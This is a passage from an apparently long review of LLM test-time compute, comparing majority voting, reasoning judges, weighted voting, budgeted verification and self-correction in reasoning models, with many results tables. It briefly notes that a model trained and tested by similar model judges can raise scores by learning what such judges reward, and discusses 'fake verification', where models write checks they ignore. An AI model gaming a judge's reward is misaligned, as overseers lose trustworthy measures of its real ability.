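| Llama-3.3-70B | No | GPQA Diamond | – | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B | No | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Judging eventually becomes the better use of computation because voting over more solutions stops improving accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, this happened at around 128 solutions, after which more votes did not change the chosen answers.

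QwQ-32B, the only reasoning model in the table, needed the least extra computation for its gain. Either better judging or the choice of problems could explain this. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The quality of the judge matters, since the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B judge needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation that the untrained version needed to reach the same score.

Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to split a budget between solutions and judgments. For the fine-tuned Llama judge, the best number of solutions grew as *C*^0.57 and the best number of judgments per solution as *C*^0.39. With ten times the budget, it is therefore best to sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and judge each about 2.5 times as often. (The exponents add up to nearly 1 because the cost is roughly proportional to *S* × *V* when there are many judgments.)

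### Judging against scoring models

Kim and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They had three non-reasoning models write 64 solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and science. Conventional scoring models, such as process reward models, chose from all 64. Distilled R1 models chose from 8, but wrote out their reasoning about each step and about the whole solution, and the researchers averaged the step-based and whole-solution scores. They chose 64 and 8 to make total computation roughly comparable.

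A single solution was right 38.2% of the time on average. The table shows the average after different judges had chosen.

| Judge | Kind | Best of 8 (%) | Best of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scores the whole solution | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Chat, written judgment | 45.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 50.1 | – |
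| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 52.0 | – |

Kim and colleagues claim that reasoning judges given 8 solutions outperform scoring models given 64 by 4.3 to 6.6 points. The 6.6-point figure matches the 32-billion-parameter judge's lead over the Skywork model, but the same judge leads the 72-billion-parameter process reward model by only 1.4 points.

Comparing the distilled model with the chat model tests the effect of reasoning training more directly. When both judged only the whole solution, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model reached 51.1% with 8 solutions, while the chat model, which is more than twice its size, reached 45.9%. Giving the chat model 64 solutions didn't help, probably because every extra solution is another chance for a wrong one to score highly.

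These results don't contradict those of Singhi and colleagues, because the published comparison doesn't include majority voting. The comparison shows that a good judge with 8 solutions can beat a weaker judge with 64, but not that the good judge can beat a majority vote among 64.

Judging is also a poor use of a model that solves problems much better than the model it judges. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 16.7% to 23.3% by choosing among 8 solutions. But the judge solved 50.0% of the problems in one attempt, so having it write the solutions would have been far better.

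Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment where the distilled model judged its own solutions. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 50.0% to 66.7% when it chose among 8 solutions, or to 73.3% when it read its full reasoning trace for the overall verdict. The best of the scoring models reached 60.0% with 64 solutions, and one process reward model lowered the score to 40.0%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 60.0% and 66.7% is two problems.

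### Choosing, searching and revising

A judge can also guide a solution while the solver is still writing it, or suggest revisions afterwards. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares these uses with a benchmark called JETTS. It covers mathematics, programming and instruction following, except that the test of guiding a solution in progress leaves out instruction following. The ten judges tested had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and none was a long-reasoning model.

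For choosing and searching, they measured a judge's helpfulness as

(score with the judge − score without it) / (score with a perfect judge − score without it)

The score without a judge comes from the solver's default response, so a judge with a helpfulness of 0 adds nothing.

- **Choosing among ten responses.** The best judge had a helpfulness of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the best scoring model. But no judge reliably beat majority voting on GSM8K and MATH.
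- **Searching step by step.** The solver proposes several next steps and the judge decides which to continue. The best judge scored 0.14, and a process reward model with only 7 billion parameters scored 0.20.
- **Revising after a critique.** No judge's critiques produced better results than both the default response and a simple choice among ten. The critiques often dwelt on style and missed real mistakes.

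Judges with about a tenth as many parameters as the solver made its mathematics results worse on average. They generally chose better when they compared responses in pairs, but *N* responses make *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 responses and 2,016 for 64. Rating each response separately takes much less computation, but the judges often gave several responses the same top rating, so the final choice among them was random.

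### Adding a cheap score to the vote

Weighted voting combines judging with voting by counting each solution's vote in proportion to its score. Suppose five solutions give answer A with an average score of 0.3, four give B with an average of 0.5, and one gives C with a score of 0.8, the highest of all. A majority vote picks A and best-of-N picks C. Weighted voting picks B because B's scores total 2.0, compared with 1.5 for A and 0.8 for C.

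Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, using the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1, a reasoning model, as the solver. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scoring model to rank right solutions above wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 32 solutions per problem.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
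|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest score | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The scoring model did worse than voting on all three mathematics sets when used alone. Combining it with voting improved every result by 0.5 to 2.5 points and took about 2% more computation.

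The researchers also compared it with Heimdall, a judge trained from the same distilled model to write out its reasoning. One round of Heimdall's judgments took over 50% more computation than writing the 32 solutions. On AIME 2025, combining scores with votes beat Heimdall until the computation allowed reached 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per problem. By the researchers' figures, that is enough to write and score about 34 solutions, or to write 8 or 9 and have Heimdall judge each one twice. With more computation, Heimdall could do better, because extra solutions helped less and less.

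A model can also combine several attempts by writing a new final answer. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, gave Qwen3-8B a total of 24,000 thinking tokens per problem. On AIME 2024 it scored 66.7% with one long attempt and 63.3% with a vote among three shorter ones. It scored 80.0% when it made three attempts and merged them into one answer in a further call. That is four more problems out of 30 than it solved with one long attempt, and a distilled R1 model with 8 billion parameters gained nothing from merging on the same problems. As with repairs after a critique, some of the gain may come from solving the problem again.

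### Saving the expensive check for doubtful cases

Some checks, such as having an expert read the response, are too expensive to run every time. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) combine a strong check of this kind with a weak one that scores each response from 0 to 1. They prove that if the score equals the chance that the response is right, the best policy needs only two thresholds. It rejects responses that score below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one and sends the rest to the strong check.

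Suppose a wrong acceptance or a wrong rejection is four times as bad as running a strong check. Accepting a response with a score of 0.9 then has an expected harm of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 checks, so the strong check isn't worth running. At a score of 0.6, the expected harm is 1.6 checks for accepting and 2.4 for rejecting. Both are more than one check, so the strong check is worth running, as it is for any score between the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75.

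The weak check must also settle some cases on its own. If a model is right half the time, a judge that gives every response a 0.5 chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated, but every response still goes to the strong check.

Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the thresholds as it runs. It also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong check, because errors in the weak check's confident verdicts would otherwise go undetected. On small Sudoku puzzles, the model solved 33.6% with the weak check alone and 44.2% when the strong check examined every step, which took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. When the algorithm combined the two checks, the model solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, keeping about 90% of the gain with 54% of the strong checks.

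The savings were smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. Combining weak and strong checks reached 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, while giving every solution a strong check reached 63.5% with 2.8. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several checks that share one budget. A solution has to pass all of them, so checks that use little compute can run first and show which solutions are unlikely to pass.

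### When judging pays

Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, and more samples make that failure more certain. If a solver gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, with its other mistakes scattered, a large vote will nearly always pick that wrong answer. Counting only solutions accepted by a judge would reverse this result if the judge accepted 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. For every 100 solutions, the right answer would keep about 18 votes and the common mistake about 6.

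In this example, the common wrong answer still wins if the judge accepts it more than 60% of the time, which could easily happen when a model judges its own solutions. Judging also can't help unless the solver finds the right answer at least once, and a sample of 8 solutions here would contain no right answer 17% of the time.

Singhi and colleagues' results fit this account. With large budgets, judging beat voting by up to 30% in relative terms on the hardest MATH problems, and its largest gain came on AIME 2024, which was much harder for the same model.

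Judging is also useful when there are no matching answers to count, since two correct programs or proofs can be written quite differently. Developers already rely on repeated grading for proofs. On LeetCode programming problems, Kim and colleagues found that reasoning judges clearly beat scoring models, whose results were badly hurt by wrong picks as the number of candidates grew. Using the older judges in JETTS mostly gave worse programming results than taking the solver's default response.

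## Are the gains confined to tasks that a program can check?

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics, programming and planning. Developers trained reasoning models mainly on problems of this kind, so the gains could plausibly stop there, though the limits may differ for solving and judging.

### Why solving improved first in mathematics and code

RLVR needs a very large number of automatic checks, about 5.3 million in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. A script can compare that many final answers or run that many sets of test cases, but no panel of experts could grade that many essays or legal opinions.

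Jason Wei, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, generalised this in 2025 into what he called the verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. The law is about training on the task itself, so it leaves open whether training on checkable tasks also makes a model better at other tasks.

OpenAI's launch of o1 in September 2024 gave an early hint that the gains were uneven. People compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended prompts. They preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. This result is now mostly of historical interest because it describes the first reasoning model OpenAI released, and preferences don't measure correctness.

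### Easy to check, but no better for thinking

The answer to a short factual question is about as easy to check as the answer to a mathematics problem, because a program or a small model can compare it with a known answer. If the gains depended only on how easily an answer can be checked, reasoning should help with factual questions too.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested this on 14 reasoning models without access to a search engine. They used three sets of questions: SimpleQA, which covers topics from science to art; FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people ask about; and FRAMES, which requires combining several facts. They told most of the models to answer only when sure, then made the models think for longer by raising the effort setting or the token budget, or by adding "Wait" when a model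 was about to stop.

For most models, more reasoning barely changed accuracy. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting and got almost the same share of questions right. The clearest exceptions were the two Gemini 2.5 models, which gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but nothing more when it rose to 2,048. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to the smallest budgets having cut the reasoning short.

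Longer thinking did change how often some models gave wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20b answered incorrectly rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lower reasoning setting. In one trace, it first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the date, which was wrong.

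The researchers' explanation is that thinking only processes what the model already contains. Let *A* be the correct answer to a question, *M* the trained model and *Y* everything the model writes in response. If the question itself gives no clue to *A*, then *Y* can depend on *A* only through *M*, and so

*I*(*A*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. More thinking changes *Y* but not *M*, so it can't raise the limit on the right. The argument applies to facts such as a stranger's birthday. It doesn't apply to an equation, because the equation determines its own solution and a model can work it out without having seen it before. FRAMES lies somewhere in between, which may be why GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points there when effort went from low to medium.

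The experiment varied how long the models thought, not how developers had trained them, so none of this shows that reasoning training left factual accuracy unchanged. Zhao and colleagues also say that switching thinking on can still work better than leaving it off, though additional thinking after that adds little.

### Gains without a program

Models have also improved at some tasks that no program can check, most clearly at writing proofs. The best model in Petrov and colleagues' USAMO test earned less than a third of the points, but GPT-5.4 later solved about half of the research-level problems in IMProofBench, which are no easier than the USAMO's.

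Part of the reason is that developers can replace the program with a judge, as Qu and colleagues did when they trained QED-Nano to write proofs. For open-ended work, the judge can use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and the verdicts add up to a reward. Rao and Callison-Burch note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) that developers now use such verdicts as training rewards as well as benchmark scores.

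This weakens the claim that reasoning training works only where a program can check the result, but it is compatible with Wei's law, since a rubric makes a task easier to verify. The gains are also harder to trust, because if a model judge supplies the reward and a similar judge scores the final test, a model can improve its score by learning what such judges reward. Proofs are still mathematics, so progress on them is weak evidence of progress in law or medicine.

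### Switching a judge's thinking on and off

Researchers have used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without thinking first, to test whether judging follows the same pattern. *Reasoning Is Not Free* compared the two modes in judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge received a prompt and two responses and had to pick the better response. The pairs came from the benchmarks JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

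Thinking helped judges most in mathematics and programming, where the gain per extra token was also largest. In safety and knowledge, the gains were small, and some judges did worse with thinking on. A benchmark's average therefore depends heavily on its mix of subjects. Half of JudgeBench's 620 pairs, for instance, test knowledge, and only about a quarter test mathematics or code.

The researchers read individual cases and found that thinking helped when the judge had to check something explicitly, such as an intermediate step. It made no difference when the better response was obvious, and it did harm when the judge began to weigh considerations irrelevant to the question.

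They also trained a small router that decides, for each pair, whether the judge should think. On data like that used to train it, the router matched the accuracy of a judge that always thinks, and often beat it, with about half the computation. Much of the thinking was therefore unnecessary, but the judge could not identify which part. When the researchers asked the 4-billion-parameter model whether it needed to think, it chose thinking for nearly every pair.

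*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports RewardBench results by category, with judges seeing every pair of responses in both orders. The table covers two of its three Qwen3 judges. The last column shows the share of the larger judge's errors that disappeared when thinking was enabled, which makes it easier to compare categories with different initial error rates.

| Category | 1.7B, thinking off (%) | 1.7B, on (%) | 4B, off (%) | 4B, on (%) | 4B, errors removed (%) |
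|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.5 | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 20 |
| Chat Hard | 46.6 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 78.8 | 47 |
| Safety | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 | 87.7 | 22 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 65.8 | 86.9 | 77.1 | 96.1 | 83 |

Thinking added about 10 points to each judge's average across the four categories, even for the smallest judge, which has 0.6 billion parameters. But the gain was about 20 points in mathematics and code and almost nothing in safety.

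Chat Hard doesn't fit a simple division between checkable and uncheckable tasks. It contains ordinary requests, many of them paired with a response that looks appealing but fails to do what the user asked. The 4-billion-parameter judge gained nearly as many points here as in mathematics and code. (The paper says that Chat Hard consistently had the largest gap between the two modes, but in its own table the gap is larger in the Reasoning category for all three judges.)

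In the Safety category, thinking helped less than a rubric that described what a proper refusal contains and penalised refusals of harmless requests. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored 95.3% with the rubric and no thinking, against 87.7% with thinking and no rubric. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the corresponding scores were 84.5% and 71.7%. The smallest judge did slightly worse with the rubric, which it may have been too weak to apply.

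Thinking also made verdicts more stable, again mainly in mathematics and code. When the order of the two responses was swapped, the 4-billion-parameter judge gave the same verdict on 76% of mathematics and code pairs without thinking and on 96% with it. On safety pairs, the figure rose from 89% to 93%.

Because these studies compare a model with itself, they show where thinking helps a judge, but not what reasoning training contributed.

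### A reasoning model and a chat model from one base

A comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3 comes closer to isolating the effect of the training, since the two share a base model. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had both models and several other judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions. Without using human labels, they measured how often a judge's verdict on a pair changed when the order of the answers was reversed. The table shows this instability in percent, so lower is better. In the hard set, one model wrote all six answers, so they were similar in quality.

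| Type of question | Hard set: V3 | Hard set: R1 | Easy set: V3 | Easy set: R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.0 | 27.6 | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| Staying on topic | 53.3 | 43.4 | 14.6 | 8.7 |
| Factual accuracy | 45.5 | 41.0 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Following precise instructions | 45.5 | 45.1 | 18.5 | 14.2 |
| Safety | 40.3 | 39.8 | 17.3 | 12.4 |

On the hard set, R1 was far steadier than V3 in mathematics and practically the same in safety and instruction following, the same pattern as with the Qwen3 judges. On the easy set, R1 was steadier for every type of question, and its lead was smallest in mathematics. A steady judge can still be wrong, although Feng and colleagues found that judges with unstable verdicts generally had higher error rates too. The hard-set results are weak support for the idea that reasoning training improves judging mainly in mathematics, and the easy-set results are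 evidence against it.

They also varied the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b and found that higher effort made its verdicts more consistent, though they call the gain minor. Instability fell by 16.1% when a judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to every pair of answers.

### Law and rubric scores

Law is a useful test because it involves long arguments but very little mathematics. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of responses to legal tasks in Chinese, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each task, an automatic procedure scored the responses, and the researchers kept a pair only if a human reader confirmed which response was better.

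Five models judged the legal pairs with and without thinking. Four did better with it, and the researchers conclude that thinking usually helps, but the gains were very small. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 86.2% to 86.9%, and the largest gain, for Qwen3-4B, was 1.7 points. Qwen3-8B lost 0.9 points. On average, the five judges gained 0.6 points, or about eight pairs. Qwen3-4B had gained 10.5 points on RewardBench, even though it had less room to improve there than on the legal pairs, where it scored only 73% without thinking.

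A reference answer helped much more than thinking, which had added only 0.9 points. It raised Qwen3-14B's score from 77.8% to 86.1%. The score rose most, by 14 points, on the tasks that test legal knowledge, apparently because the judge had not known the law. References were less useful on the document-drafting tasks, and two of the five judges in that test got worse when they had one.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges on rubric criteria in nine collections of human ratings. The rated texts included chemistry answers, replies to health questions, essays by language learners and chatbot conversations. They compared three language-model judges that reasoned before answering, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, with two "decision models", which read the same criteria but write no text and return a probability for each permitted answer.

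The language models were rarely clearly better than the two decision models, which suggests that working through a criterion at length was not important. Jev, one of the decision models, was significantly less accurate than the language models in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly more accurate in another 4. The other, Perplexity's Decider, was significantly less accurate in 5 and more accurate in 8. The researchers' main conclusions stayed the same when they repeated the language models' judgments at high reasoning effort.

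The two kinds of judge also made the same mistakes. When Jev was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. On criteria with several levels, such as a score for the quality of an essay, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters, and most of them gave lower scores than the raters did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics didn't state. A judge can't work out such conventions by reasoning more. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, always predicting the same level was right 60% of the time, while the three language models were right 39% to 55% of the time.

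### Familiar material, or steps to work through?

Thinking helps judges unevenly, and there are two possible explanations. Reasoning training may carry over only to material that resembles the training problems. Alternatively, thinking may help with any judgment that has steps to work through, and mathematics and code may have more of them. Both explanations predict large gains in mathematics and code, so telling them apart requires judgments that have steps but involve neither.

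The Chat Hard results favour the explanation based on steps. A judge can split an instruction into requirements and check each response against them, and thinking removed nearly half of the 4-billion-parameter judge's errors on Chat Hard. The legal analysis results seem to favour the explanation based on familiar material. Legal analysis has plenty of steps, but thinking raised the five judges' scores on those pairs by only 0.7 points on average. However, when Huang and colleagues had a sample of the legal analysis pairs labelled again, the human readers agreed on only 65% of them. Labels this uncertain could easily hide a real improvement in judging.

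A model can also judge facts well without working through any steps. *The Future of Facts* trained eight open models on sentences containing 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could produce it themselves. A similar gap appears with real facts that the training data covered only moderately well. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Its advantage as a judge came from what it had seen in training, which would explain why more effort improved its factual judgments so little.

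That study distinguishes this factual gap from a computational gap, where checking a solution takes less work than finding it, and an aesthetic gap, where a model can recognise good writing that it couldn't produce. Thinking has a clear use only for the computational gap. For the other two, the judge mostly needs a fact or a standard, and the results in law and safety suggest that supplying one directly works better than relying on thinking.

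The line between these cases isn't fixed, because whether a judgment has steps can depend on how someone poses it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* shows this with medical notes that an AI system writes from a recorded consultation. The researchers removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then tested whether a judge scored the faulty note below the intact version. Eight judge designs did so for 79% to 94% of the additions and alterations, but for only 50% to 63% of the omissions, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt and taking several votes didn't produce usable detection.

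Breaking the question "is anything missing?" into smaller ones did help. The judge first listed the facts established in the consultation, then looked for each one in the note. When a single prompt told the model to do all of this in one call, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the intact ones. A separate pipeline that checked one fact at a time flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively.

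This supports the explanation based on steps, since the judge improved once it had a procedure to follow, even on material far from mathematics. Thinking may help a judge follow such a procedure, which would fit the earlier result that high effort and a higher token limit improved a judge given a detailed prompt for these notes. The better of the two methods still missed more than 60% of the notes with omissions, and both failed when the missing fact was mentioned elsewhere in the note.

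## Does training a model to solve problems also teach it to check them?

Before reasoning models, many researchers believed that a language model couldn't correct its own reasoning without outside help. Much of the evidence came from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had a model answer a question, review its answer, then answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

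| Model | GSM8K, first answer | GSM8K, after two rounds | CommonSenseQA, first answer | CommonSenseQA, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Every score fell, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one.

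Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%. But a model that learns its answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong can pick another option, so this gain didn't require the model to judge its own answers.

How far the scores fell also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's default prompt included an instruction to report any serious problems, which may have led it to find some. With an instruction only to verify its answer and explain, the model lost half a percentage point, or one question in 200, on each test after two rounds. For that model, there is good evidence that self-review didn't help, but little evidence that it did harm.

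DeepSeek-R1 seemed to check its own work. Researchers came to use the term "aha moment" for the point where a model stops to re-examine its work, as R1-Zero did when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." If these were real checks, RLVR had taught a skill that prompting had failed to bring out. This was plausible because a 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, had concluded that large-scale fine-tuning makes self-correction possible.

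### Does "wait" change the answer?

A reasoning trace often reaches an answer well before it ends. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used this to separate solving from later checking. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that stated a possible answer, and people who reviewed 100 traces agreed with 94% of its marks. A program then compared each answer with the next in the same trace. In the earlier invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the first answer would be 24 and the second 27, so the re-check between them would count as a correction.

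More than 90% of the re-checks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

*The First Impression Problem* (2025) uses a simpler method. It splits a trace at words such as "Wait" and "But" and finds the earliest piece that contains the final answer. This measures how much a model writes after first reaching that answer, but it can't detect corrections because it doesn't look for answers the model later abandoned.

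If a model's first answer is usually right, most of its checks should confirm it, so the figures from Kang and colleagues don't show that checking is nearly useless. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that later thinking fixes, and another of their experiments allows a rough estimate. They trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it had stated an answer, which lowered the model's average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Without the detector, later thinking removed 3.8 of 19.1 points of error, or about a fifth. It removed more than half of the errors on MATH500, the easiest set, but only about a sixth on AIME 2025. (These estimates are too high if the detector sometimes stopped the model before it had reached an answer.) Checking may catch slips on easy problems without repairing a mistaken approach to a hard one.

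Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of first answers rose by 4.6 points, while the contribution of later re-checking rose by 0.3 points. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 7.7 and 0.1 points. By this measure, training improved the models' first answers but barely changed their ability to correct them.

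But the measure misses any check that comes before the first complete answer. If a model catches a sign error halfway through a derivation and so gets its first answer right, that counts as solving. Both models had also learned to write long traces by imitating DeepSeek-R1 before this training began, so the comparison leaves out any checking they learned then.

Training on examples of successful correction didn't make two chat models better at correcting their own answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning traces for about 6,000 problems. They varied the share of traces in which a wrong answer was corrected, from none to all. Whatever the share, the chance that a wrong answer would be followed by a right one stayed at about 5% for Llama and 4% for Qwen.

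Traces with more re-checking made better training material. With the same number of training tokens, models trained on traces with six stated answers scored about 4 points higher than models trained on traces with one. Nearly all of this gain came from better first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra passages help because they show several ways to approach the same problem.

### Checks that a model writes and ignores

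Whether an answer changes is a crude test, because a check could affect the model's confidence without changing its answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of each step more finely. They cut a trace off after a given step, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability it gave to its original final answer. They repeated this after making small random changes to the numbers in that step, in all the earlier steps, or in both. The step's score is

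½ (|*P*₁₁ − *P*₁₀| + |*P*₀₁ − *P*₀₀|)

where the first subscript is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and the second is 1 if the step itself is intact. Suppose the probability is 0.95 with everything intact and 0.94 with only the step altered. With the earlier steps altered, it is 0.40 if the step is intact and 0.10 if it isn't. The score is then ½ (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. The model hardly needs this step when the rest of its work is sound, but the step can partly rescue it when the rest is wrong.

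Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On competition problems from MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In some cases, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers. This is the clearest evidence of what Chen and colleagues call "fake verification", because the model didn't use the correct result that was already in the text.

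The researchers then computed the average difference between the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally as it reads) on high-scoring and low-scoring steps. When they added this difference to the hidden states for an ignored check, the model recovered the right answer in up to about 51% of cases. So a model can often use a check it would otherwise ignore.

The intervention seems to control whether a model uses a step, regardless of whether the step is correct. It also made models follow steps with planted errors, and in a distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters, it turned about half of the right answers tested into wrong ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the hidden states had represented the earlier error all along.

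### The same models, trained to solve or to judge

So far, this section has covered checks within a model's own trace. Chen and colleagues tested whether training a model to solve problems also makes it better at judging finished solutions. They took three Qwen2.5 chat models of different sizes and trained two copies of each for 1,000 steps on the same math problems. One copy earned rewards only for correct answers, and the other only for correctly judging its own answers.

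Both copies then judged solutions written by a distilled R1 model and solved problems from six benchmarks. In the table, "solver" is the copy trained to solve and "judge" is the copy trained to judge.

| Model size | Judging accuracy, untrained (%) | Solver (%) | Judge (%) | Problems solved: solver (%) | Judge (%) | Tokens per problem: solver | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
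| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Training the models to solve problems changed their judging accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Training them to judge raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points. The copies trained to judge solved about as many problems as the copies trained to solve, and used 24% to 74% fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to self-verify improves generation, but learning to generate doesn't improve self-verification.

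The result for the largest model weakens the first half of that conclusion. At 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training improved judging by almost the same amount, and the copies finished 0.7 points apart. The smallest model gained the most, but it started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to give a usable verdict at all. Chen and colleagues did not test larger models, and changes of about 0, −5 and +4 points across three sizes don't establish a trend.

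It is also unclear how much the training improved solving. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces scores for the same chat models before any such training. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 73.8% of MATH500, while the copy that Chen and colleagues trained to solve problems scored 70.9%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 61.0% before training and 59.6% after. The training looks much more effective on AMC 2023, another competition set, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.6% before and 65.3% after. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sampling settings. But if solving hardly improved on some benchmarks, there was less reason to expect judging to improve.

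Chen and colleagues also tested whether training on separate verdicts helps a model check its work inside a trace. They had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked the models to continue from there. The copy trained to judge reached the right answer clearly more often than the untrained model, while the copy trained to solve did so only slightly more often. Training on verdicts therefore seems to have helped the model recover from errors, although it may simply have solved the problem again, as it may have when repairing solutions after a critique.

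### Why rewards for answers can make a checker lenient

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, studied how checking changes during reinforcement learning in tiny models with 1 to 16 million parameters. These models multiply integers or solve Sudoku puzzles without using ordinary language. After each step, the model marks its work as right or wrong, and it discards and retries any step it marks wrong. The models first learn this marking from labelled examples. They then go through reinforcement learning, where the reward depends only on the final answer.

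Even weak checking helps in this setup. In a simplified version where one wrong step ruins the solution, let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right. The chance that an accepted step is right is then

μ·TPR / (μ·TPR + (1 − μ)(1 − TNR))

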